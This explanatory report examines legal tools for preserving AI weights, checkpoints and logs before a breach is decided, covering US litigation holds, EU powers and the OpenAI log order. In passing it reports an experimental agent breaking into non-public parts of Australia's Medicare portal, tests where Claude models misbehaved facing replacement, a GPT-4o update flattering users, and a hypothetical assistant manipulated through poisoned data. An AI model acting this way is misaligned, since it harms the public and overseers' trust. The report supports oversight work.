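# Preservation and Freezing Orders for AI Model Weights, Checkpoints and Logs Before a Breach Is Decided

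## What evidence could vanish before a breach is decided?

A preservation order is an instruction from a court or another authority to keep specified evidence unchanged until further notice. Judges have long issued such orders for paper files, emails and hard drives. A similar order could bind an artificial intelligence (AI) developer or a state suspected of crossing an agreed limit on AI. The evidence would include the AI system itself and records of how its developer built it and what it did.

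A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that an agreement or a law forbids outright. An adjudicator is any body with the power to rule that somebody crossed a red line, such as a court, a regulator, an arbitral tribunal (a private panel whose decision the parties agree to accept) or a treaty body. A breach finding is its formal decision that somebody did. Months or years can pass between the first suspicion and the finding, and during that time most of the evidence normally sits on the suspect's own computers. Automatic deletion or a routine storage clean-up can destroy it even if nobody acts in bad faith.

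Courts and regulators have ordered AI companies to keep logs and internal records. As of December 2026, no publicly known order appears to have put the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) under seal.

### Weights, checkpoints, training records and logs

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its code determine what it does. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, but they fit on a few ordinary drives. Anyone with the weights and the code can run the model again and test it, so weights are the best evidence of what a model could do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that would require developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model at scale.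 If a developer is accused of faking the result, independent experts can repeat the test only if that model's weights still exist. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work of checking any rule on AI is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that others can test them.

Weights are poor evidence of past events. A weights file contains no record of who used the model last June or what an agent (a model that operates other software by itself) did to somebody's server.

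A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, often with the extra data needed to resume training from that point. A dated series of checkpoints lets an investigator work out roughly when a dangerous ability appeared and whether the developer kept training afterwards. If a developer secretly retrains a model to remove a forbidden ability and then offers the new version for inspection, the earlier checkpoints would still have that ability. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so developers have an innocent reason to delete most of them.

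Training records cover the data, settings, code and events of a training run. They matter most for rules about what a developer may train. If a treaty caps the number of operations used to train a single model, for example, the finished weights allow at best an estimate of that number, and the training records are the natural place to look for the actual figure.

Logs record what a system did, including prompts, outputs, tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software) and the events of a training run. If the suspected breach is an act, such as an agent breaking into a computer, the logs are the main evidence of it. Emails, chat messages, test reports and incident tickets are the evidence of who knew about it and when. Courts have long experience of ordering companies to keep ordinary business documents like these.

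Any of this evidence has to withstand a challenge from the other side. For a file that does not change, an investigator computes a hash and starts a chain of custody. The hash is a short digital fingerprint that comes out differently if any part of the file changes, and the chain of custody is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. This method works well for weights but much less well for a database that its operator edits every hour.

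### The order of decay

Investigators of ordinary computer crime follow an order of volatility, collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. They copy a machine's memory before its disks, for example. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a version for AI systems with nine layers, ordered from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Layer | What it holds | What it takes to capture it |
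|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Intermediate results on the AI chips while the model computes an answer | Instruments in place beforehand; the chips may overwrite this memory within a single request |
| 2. Assembled context window | The full text that reached the model: the user's prompt, the operator's standing instructions, any retrieved documents | Logging or interception at the time; otherwise it usually goes when the request ends |
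| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and an agent's outgoing commands | Network capture already running |
| 4. Host memory | The working state of the serving and agent software | Ordinary memory forensics, though tools for reading AI software this way are weak |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | An operator who switched logging on |
| 6. Retrieval stores | The document collections that a model searches | A dated snapshot, since the live store keeps changing |
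| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of an agent's actions, and the notes it accumulates | Agent software that saves them, which is common but not certain |
| 8. Checkpoints and weights | The model itself | Access to the holder's storage |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Access to the original developer |

For someone drafting an order, the important boundary is between the fourth layer and the fifth. The first four layers have almost always gone before anybody suspects anything, and no judge can order a company to keep what no longer exists. For those layers, an order can at most require the developer to start recording from now on. The text that reached the model survives only if a log captured it, so in practice the second layer depends on the fifth. Legislation can help by requiring logs in advance, as the European Union's AI Act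 does by mandating automatic event logging in the systems it classes as high-risk.

The middle layers last for days or months, depending on settings the operator chose for cost or privacy reasons. A quick preservation order makes the most difference for these layers.

The bottom two layers are stable only in a limited sense, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it decays in the normal running of a system. A weights file will sit unchanged on a drive for years, but its owner can delete it in a minute. The two researchers acknowledge that a provider may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. The ranking is therefore a good guide to accidental loss but a weak guide to deliberate deletion. It is also a reasoned proposal, and nobody has yet measured survival times across real cases. The researchers describe the investigation procedure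 they build on it as a first scaffold. One company's deletion settings could easily remove its agent traces sooner than its serving logs.

### Who can reach it

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by their level of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, training data and training records. One with grey-box access has logs, prompts, retrieval stores and agent traces from deployment, but not the model's internals. One with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

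In one hypothetical case, a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, an entry planted in the retrieval store, instructions hidden in a prompt, a model update, or a weak check on transactions. The model's provider can examine the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has the logs and can show, with medium confidence, that the suspicious retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator has transcripts and a version number, so it can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

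Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the pattern behind this the "volatility reachability inversion". Only someone who was recording at the time can get the most fleeting evidence. The most lasting evidence, which is often the best for explaining a cause, usually stays with the provider, so outsiders have trouble getting either kind.

The usual advice, to collect the most volatile evidence within reach, is therefore of little use to a regulator, who can reach very little evidence. A legal order might provide the access that more forensic skill will not. Weights and training data do not decay by themselves, so an order that arrives three months late may still preserve them if the holder has not deleted them. The regulator would also need some assurance that the model it receives is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation" for this purpose, a verifiable,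 timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version behind it.

Disputes between states add a further difficulty, because a state may hide some of its training runs. Baker and colleagues call such hidden uses of large computing clusters "undeclared" and the uses a state reports "declared". An adjudicator can order a state to keep the checkpoints of a declared training run, but it cannot usefully describe an undeclared run until somebody detects it, for example through intelligence work or a whistleblower.

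### Eighty-three days in Australia

One case gives an idea of the delays involved. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. It then got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and searched internal files and source code for the answer.

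Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach and its disclosure, drawn mostly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent broke into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

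A different developer might delete its logs after 30 days. It would have deleted its logs of 19 June on 19 July, 24 days before 12 August and 53 days before the email. A court preservation order issued within an hour of the email would not have saved any of them.

OpenAI, by contrast, found the intrusion by reviewing past runs, so the records it needed still existed in August, and its email offered Services Australia "supporting evidence". But the discovery owed much to luck, because OpenAI began the review only after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Australian authorities had no reason to ask for anything until September.

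The surviving logs could also help explain a discrepancy in OpenAI's statements. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology that OpenAI published on 28 September and Gibson reproduced, the company listed credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Perhaps the review had progressed by then, or perhaps the two passages use the word differently. An outsider cannot tell from the statements, but someone with the agent's logs probably could, and the agency's server records might also help.

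### Keep it, hand it over, do not move it, stop running it

People who call for "freezing" or "seizing" a model may mean any of four orders, which have quite different effects.

A preservation order leaves evidence where it is and forbids its owner to alter or delete it. A retention order does the same for documents and data that a regulator instructs a company to keep because it may later ask for them. The duty can also arise without an order. Once a party expects a legal dispute, it must suspend routine deletion, which is called a litigation hold. Destroying or altering evidence in breach of any of these duties is called spoliation. These duties do not let outsiders see the evidence or stop the developer from using the model. Answering users' questions does not ordinarily change a model's weights, and a developer that wants to train the model further can save a copy first.

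Orders to hand evidence over take it out of its owner's sole control. The most drastic is the search order, or Anton Piller order. A court makes it without warning the other side, which must then let named people enter its premises, search for evidence, and copy or remove it. Sequestration means taking or sealing evidence so that its owner can no longer alter it. Escrow is less drastic: the owner deposits the evidence with a neutral third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. All of these protect better against a dishonest owner than an order to keep the evidence does. But they also increase the risk of theft, because a second copy of a frontier model could be stolen too.

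A freezing injunction, or Mareva injunction, comes from disputes about money. It stops a party from moving or disposing of assets so as to defeat a later judgment. Applied to weights, it might stop a developer from selling them or sending them to an affiliate abroad. By itself, it would not necessarily stop the developer from retraining the model at home.

An order to stop running a model is meant to protect the public while the case goes on, whereas the first three orders are meant to preserve evidence. It requires far more of the adjudicator, who must decide that the model is dangerous enough to switch off before deciding whether anybody broke a rule. It can also destroy evidence that the other three orders are meant to preserve. Shutting down a server wipes its working memory, the first and fourth layers of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list, so an investigator who wants that memory must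 capture it before the shutdown.

International courts use the term "provisional measures" for binding orders they make before deciding a case. The term describes when the court acts, so a provisional measure could take any of the four forms.

### Which red lines exist

All of this assumes a rule that someone could break and a body that could act on a suspected breach. As of early December 2026, there are few such rules. The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, and public authorities enforce it. Most other rules are voluntary or still under discussion.

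The most prominent commitment by developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six US companies signed on 29 September. Connor Martin, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in it is legally binding. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The principles that King Charles launched on 4 December with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are even looser. The foundation that helped arrange them said they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out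 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Governments have agreed on even less. The US and Chinese presidents met in Washington on 25 September and agreed only to keep talking and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted such rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them (Mills, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026). Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to build a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called in September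 for international red lines on AI, which governments have not yet agreed on (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

None of these voluntary or international initiatives appears to name a body that could order a developer or a state to preserve evidence while a dispute is pending. Several have not produced a binding text that could name one. For now, anyone who wants such an order has to seek it from a court, regulator or tribunal whose powers come from outside these initiatives.

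## What must AI developers keep, and can a regulator order more?

In the United States, the duty to carry out a litigation hold comes from judge-made common law, so it applies even without a court order. It begins when the company "reasonably anticipates" litigation, which can be well before anybody files a complaint, according to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide. A subpoena, a formal investigation order, or facts that should have made the company realise somebody had a claim against it triggers the duty.

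The duty to preserve evidence does not depend on whether the victim knows about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion into the Medicare portal by 12 August 2026, and a company with such a report would struggle to persuade a US court that it did not expect legal trouble. If so, the duty to keep the agent's logs would have begun about a month before Services Australia heard of the breach.

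The best-known statement of what a litigation hold covers comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 case about a bank's lost emails. Anyone who expects to sue or be sued must keep relevant evidence that could help the other side and that exists nowhere else. A company can still delete duplicates and irrelevant files, but it must suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy evidence it has to keep.

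Weights should often meet this test. If a plaintiff alleges that a particular version of a model caused harm, nothing else can fully replace that version's weights. US rules on exchanging evidence cover "data or data compilations" in any medium, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, and weights fit that description. But no US court appears to have ruled on whether a hold covers a frontier model's weights. Checkpoints are a harder case because courts require only reasonable steps, and a developer could argue that hundreds of large intermediate copies add little to the final one.

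The company must also keep data stored outside its own computers if it has a legal right or a practical ability to obtain it, which can include logs on a supplier's servers. A company that only licenses a chatbot would have a good argument that it doesn't control the model's weights, but it may well control its own prompts and the chatbot's answers.

A legal hold can fail because someone misunderstands how long a system keeps its data. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, told staff to keep the logs of an internal tool built on OpenAI's models. The employee in charge believed the system already kept them for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. Kilpatrick recounts that the newspaper lost some logs before it noticed. The judge did not sanction the newspaper because the court found the logs irrelevant to the case.

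The main weakness of a litigation hold for red lines is that it applies only when a lawsuit is under way or expected. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise nobody can enforce in court may have no reason to expect litigation, and then it has no duty to keep anything.

### What a US court can do once the evidence has gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since 2015, sets out what a US federal judge may do when a party loses electronic evidence that it had a common-law duty to preserve. The rule does not create that duty. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that before imposing any sanction, a judge must find that the party should have preserved the information because it expected litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the information can't be restored or replaced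 from another source. Rule 37(e) therefore doesn't apply if a cloud provider has an identical copy of the deleted weights.

The consequences depend on the party's state of mind. If the party was careless and the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss at trial. To impose harsher sanctions, the judge must find an "intent to deprive", meaning that the party let the information go to stop the other side from using it in the case. The judge may then draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell a jury that it may or must do so. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, so that the party at fault loses without a trial.

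Judges cannot use their general power to punish misconduct to get around these limits. The rule's drafters excluded that option, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*.

*FinancialApps v. Envestnet*, a trade secrets case in Delaware, shows what it takes to prove intent. FinancialApps had licensed Risk Insight, software that builds financial profiles of credit applicants, to Yodlee. In 2019 it began to suspect that Yodlee and its parent company, Envestnet, were using the software to build a competing product. The best evidence was a set of access logs held by Papertrail, an outside service. The logs recorded who used Risk Insight, which functions they used and whether they copied data out of it.

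The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), written by Chad Stover, a special master whom the court appointed to look into the missing evidence, reconstructs what happened:

- On 17 May 2019, FinancialApps wrote to Yodlee asking it to preserve all relevant data.
- On 13 June, Yodlee's general counsel sent out a hold notice that expressly covered data stored with outside suppliers.
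- On 15 July, a Yodlee manager announced that executives had cleared a plan to shut down the Risk Insight systems.
- On 17 July, FinancialApps sued.
- By 23 July, Yodlee had cancelled its Papertrail account without copying the logs. Papertrail deleted them 30 days after the cancellation.

The account cost $395 a month. Stover estimated that it may have held more than 300 gigabytes of logs covering the previous year.

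Stover inferred intent from the circumstances, since nobody produced an email admitting a plan to destroy evidence. The companies had ignored their own hold notice, backed up other data but not the logs, and cancelled the account six days after the lawsuit began. They replied that they wanted to cut costs and had thought the account held only two weeks of logs. Stover found these reasons "flimsy". Two weeks was the limit on searching the logs, and the companies could have asked FinancialApps to share the cost.

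Judge Jennifer Hall adopted the recommendation on 30 December 2025. InvestmentNews' *Court sanctions Envestnet, Yodlee for destroying evidence in trade secret case* (2026) reports that she answered the complaint that the proof of intent was only circumstantial by saying that people commonly prove intent that way, even in criminal trials. She also sanctioned Envestnet, which owned the company that cancelled the account, because it had taken part in the decision to destroy the logs. FinancialApps may present evidence of the destruction at trial, and whoever decides the facts may, but need not, presume that the logs would have hurt the defendants. Hall will decide the facts herself, because she ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order* of 12 June 2026 that FinancialApps had no right to a jury.

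FinancialApps also complained, unsuccessfully, that the defendants had shut down several test copies of Risk Insight. FinancialApps itself had locked that software during the dispute, and Stover thought it unfair to blame the defendants for losing data from systems they could not get into. He was also not convinced that the data was lost. By the same reasoning, an adjudicator that locks a developer out of its own model may find it hard to blame the developer if the files are later damaged.

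An AI developer that deleted a model's weights a week after being sued could expect similar treatment. Storing one set of weights costs a large developer very little, so cost would be a poor excuse. A developer that lost checkpoints in a routine clean-up would probably face only the milder measures. Stover contrasted the Papertrail logs with an earlier case in which a system had deleted emails automatically and the court found no intent.

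Either way, the sanction comes late. Hall ruled more than six years after the logs disappeared. An adverse inference may be a fair substitute for evidence when two companies are arguing about money, but it is a poor one when the question is whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A court can presume that the deleted model was dangerous, and a developer with enough to hide might even prefer that to producing the evidence. But the presumption doesn't show what the model could do or whether a closely related model can do it too.

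### What the statutes require

Some laws require companies to keep records whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and these laws can also make a later sanction easier to obtain. *Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, explains that a court may infer intent if a party knew of a separate legal duty to keep records, usually obeyed it, and then ignored it. If the duty was meant to protect the person harmed by the loss of the records, the court may also conclude that a lawsuit by that person was foreseeable.

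The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they cover systems that it classes as high-risk, mostly because of what people use them for, such as hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the resulting logs that are under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Article 18 covers documentation, including a technical file that describes how the provider designed, trained and tested the system.

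These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them this year in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most capable models, mainly through published safety plans and incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, and its main retention duty now appears to be the same five-year rule.

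| Law | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | As above | As above |
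| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical file, quality-control records, declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market | As above |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Unredacted versions of what they publish | Five years | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Unredacted versions of what they publish | Five years | 1 January 2027 |

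None of these provisions requires anybody to keep weights or checkpoints. A developer could withdraw a model from sale and delete it the same day without breaching any of them. An investigator would then have a description of the model and perhaps its test results, but could not repeat the tests.

The six-month minimum for logs would still help. If it had applied to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, OpenAI would have had to keep the logs until at least 19 December, more than three months after it told Services Australia. But the minimum would not have applied even without the postponement, because the agent was still an experiment and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing until a system is put on the market or into use.

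### The Commission's order to X

A regulator with the right power can order preservation without relying on any of these duties. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of the year. X's users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, summarized the order as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them" (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

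The Commission issued the order under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It does not seem to have published the order or named the article it used, but Article 72 is the obvious candidate. As reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the article lets the Commission take "necessary actions" to monitor large platforms and search engines, which may include making them retain "all documents deemed to be necessary" to assess their compliance with the act.

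The Commission can use this power easily because the article does not require it to go to a judge, show that a breach is likely or open an investigation first. The Commission had not opened an investigation into the Grok deepfakes as of 8 January, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described the order as a preventive measure.

The Commission presented the order as an extension of an earlier one, but the new order added a subject as well as a year. In January 2025 the Commission had told X to keep documents about future changes to its recommender system, the software that decides which posts people see. That earlier order ran from 17 January to 31 December 2025 or until the investigation ended, whichever came first, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

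There may also have been a gap in the retention order. The earlier order was due to expire on 31 December 2025, and the Commission announced the extension eight days later, during the scandal. It may have signed the extension before announcing it. If it did not, X was under no retention order for the first week of January. It is also unclear whether the earlier order covered Grok's image tools.

The European Commission then opened a formal investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report first. The Commission also widened its older investigation of X's recommender system.

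The Commission had followed a similar sequence with TikTok in 2024. After the first round of Romania's presidential election, it ordered the platform to keep data on elections in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025, as the European Commission's *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024) records. It issued that order on 5 December and opened formal proceedings 12 days later. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can send a request for information that requires the platform to hand over the data it was ordered to keep, according to ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romania presidential elections* (2024). The Commission can therefore stop deletion quickly while it works out what to ask for.

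Eleven months after the order to X, the Grok investigation has produced no public finding. The European Commission's table of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, lists the opening of the investigation but no preliminary findings on Grok. It also records that the Commission accepted an "action plan" from X in July, but does not make clear which case the plan belongs to. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

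The retention order is due to expire on 31 December, and as of early December the Commission does not appear to have announced a renewal. It can presumably issue another order, as it did last time. If it doesn't, X may still have to keep much of the material, because plaintiffs in the United States have sued over Grok and a litigation hold would apply there. The Commission's investigation would then depend on a duty X owes to those plaintiffs under US law.

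The penalties are also a weak point. Under Article 74 of the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act's main obligations, but only up to 1% for disobeying a measure under Article 72. A company that expected the larger fine might save money by destroying the evidence. The Commission could build its case from other evidence, but the DSA has no counterpart to the American adverse inference.

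### Do "documents and data" include weights?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the order covers model weights, but its wording favours a broad reading. Regnier referred to all internal documents and data relating to Grok, and a weights file is data relating to Grok. The Commission's social media post, reproduced on Hackers' Pub, is slightly narrower and refers to documents and data "concerning Grok's features". Even so, the ability to alter a photograph is a feature, and it depends largely on the model's weights.

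Article 72 is less helpful. It lets the Commission order access to a platform's "databases and algorithms", but separately mentions a duty to retain "documents". X could argue that the drafters chose these words deliberately and that a model counts as an algorithm, which the Commission may inspect but cannot order a platform to keep. The Commission could answer that retaining documents is only one example of the "necessary actions" the article allows, and that a right to inspect an algorithm is of little use if the platform may delete it first. The Commission probably has the stronger argument, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest it in court.

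It is also unclear whether the Commission's order covers weights held by xAI. The Commission addressed the order to X, but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that xAI, a different company, develops both the chatbot and its models. The two companies have the same owner, but that does not automatically make xAI's files X's documents. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between them and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" whose risks X had to assess. That supports the Commission's case against X but does not settle whether X must preserve files on xAI's servers. In Delaware, Hall could hold Envestnet responsible because its managers had helped decide what to delete. The Commission might need similar evidence about X and xAI.

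The weights may not matter much for the current investigation, because the main charge is that X failed to assess and reduce a risk. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Emails and drafts would show whether anybody at X raised the subject and who left it out. The weights would become important if X claimed that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped the images. Independent experts could then test the version of Grok people were using in January, if somebody had kept it.

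The Commission can now also use Article 72 on OpenAI, because it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The gap between platform and developer would be smaller than it is with X, although the designated company is OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and its US parent may well own the weights.

### The Commission's powers over the models themselves

The AI Act gives the Commission a separate set of powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and ask for access through an application programming interface (a way for other software to send the model requests) or by "further appropriate technical means and tools,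 including source code". Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply much more directly to model weights than the DSA's do, because they concern the model and bind the company that made it. But they include no retention clause. Article 89 of the AI Act allows "necessary actions" to monitor providers, in almost the same words as Article 72 of the DSA. Unlike Article 72, it does not mention keeping documents. A developer would argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could reply that a retention order is an obvious monitoring step, and milder than recalling a model. Until a court rules on the question, a developer that receives such an order under the AI Act can reasonably argue that the Commission had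 no power to make it.

The Commission could try to get around the problem by immediately requesting access to a particular version of the model. A provider that deleted the version after receiving the request would find it hard to explain why it could not comply. But the request would not help if the provider had already deleted the version.

Providers must also keep up-to-date technical documentation on their general-purpose models, including how they trained them and how much computing power they used. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep each version for ten years. As with high-risk systems, the duty covers only descriptions of the model, not the model itself.

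The Commission can clearly order retention under the Digital Services Act and examine models under the AI Act. To preserve a frontier model before examining it, the Commission would have to combine these powers or interpret one of them broadly. A short amendment to Article 92 of the AI Act that let the Commission order a provider to keep a named model until it finished its evaluation would remove most of the doubt.

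### What developers keep by choice

No law requires developers to keep weights, so they largely decide what happens to their old models. Retiring a model normally means only that customers can no longer use it. The company may keep the weights for years afterwards or delete them, and the public usually cannot tell which.

GPT-4o is the most important example because OpenAI retired it while it was the subject of lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits over the model followed that November. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. It said software developers' access would not change for the time being, so it did not delete the model that day. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly how long it will keep the weights.

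OpenAI very probably has a duty to keep GPT-4o's weights, because the plaintiffs' claims are about how the model behaved and OpenAI has known about them since 2025. Rule 37(e) does not apply directly in California's state courts, where the plaintiffs sued, but judges there can also punish a party for destroying evidence. The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions, because OpenAI updated the model repeatedly without renaming it. In April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the new version flattered users too much. A hold that preserved only the last version would miss the ones that many of the plaintiffs' relatives had been talking to. The lawyers would need the weights of each version and records of which version each user received on each day.

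Anthropic has made the clearest public promise. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It mainly cited users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possible welfare of the models themselves, and tests in which Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. Preserving evidence was not a main reason, but the weights would still help an investigator if an accusation about a released model surfaced years after Anthropic retired it.

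Anthropic's promise to keep model weights does not cover some of what an investigator would most want preserved. It leaves out checkpoints, training logs, and experimental models that were never released and saw little internal use. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was roughly that kind of model. Anthropic stores the weights itself and has named no outside body that can check that it still has them. If it deleted them, outsiders might not find out until someone asked to test the model.

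## What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs?

The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI led to what appears to be the broadest order yet to keep an AI company's logs. The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023. Other publishers followed, including eight regional newspapers and the non-profit Center for Investigative Reporting, and the court papers call the whole group the News Plaintiffs. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT gives users copies of those articles. The best evidence of what ChatGPT gives users is its output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

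OpenAI keeps most of these chats, but OpenAI (2025) told the court that it removes a chat within 30 days if the user deletes it or started it as a "Temporary Chat". It also keeps logs from its application programming interface (API), which business customers use, for only 30 days. OpenAI told the Times's lawyers about these practices in February 2024 and complains that they did not object until that December. But the Times had already written to OpenAI in January 2024 to ask it to preserve ChatGPT's output.

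### Why the judge changed her mind

In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, heard the request on 22 January. She refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. If the law prevented this, she wanted OpenAI to explain "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI replied that it was reluctant to accept a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", and mentioned its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

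The News Plaintiffs tried again with a new letter on 12 May. The next day, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" every output log that it would normally have deleted. The order applied from then on, until she said otherwise, even where a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

Wang (2025), in *Order*, gave two reasons for the change. First, OpenAI had still not answered her question from January, and had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside without a court order. Second, the letter suggested that the volume of deleted chats was significant, whereas the January hearing had focused on the many billions that OpenAI kept. OpenAI had described the missing chats only as a "fraction" of the total.

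Wang ruled before OpenAI had a chance to respond to the letter. OpenAI objected strongly, because the letter accused it of deleting large batches of chats in response to events in the lawsuit, which an OpenAI employee later denied under oath. The law firm Duane Morris sums up Wang's approach as "Forward-Looking Preservation Now, Arguments Later" in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. This is sensible when evidence disappears every day, because a judge who orders preservation by mistake can cancel the order two weeks later and let the company delete the data, but she can't recover data that was deleted because she mistakenly refused. This justification gets weaker the longer the order lasts.

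### The test for a preservation order

US courts have no single test for these orders. Many use three factors from *Capricorn Power v. Siemens Westinghouse*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in Pennsylvania:

- how worried the court is that the evidence will disappear or change without an order;
- how much irreparable harm the loss would do to the party asking for the order;
- how capable the other party is of keeping the evidence, including the cost and burden.

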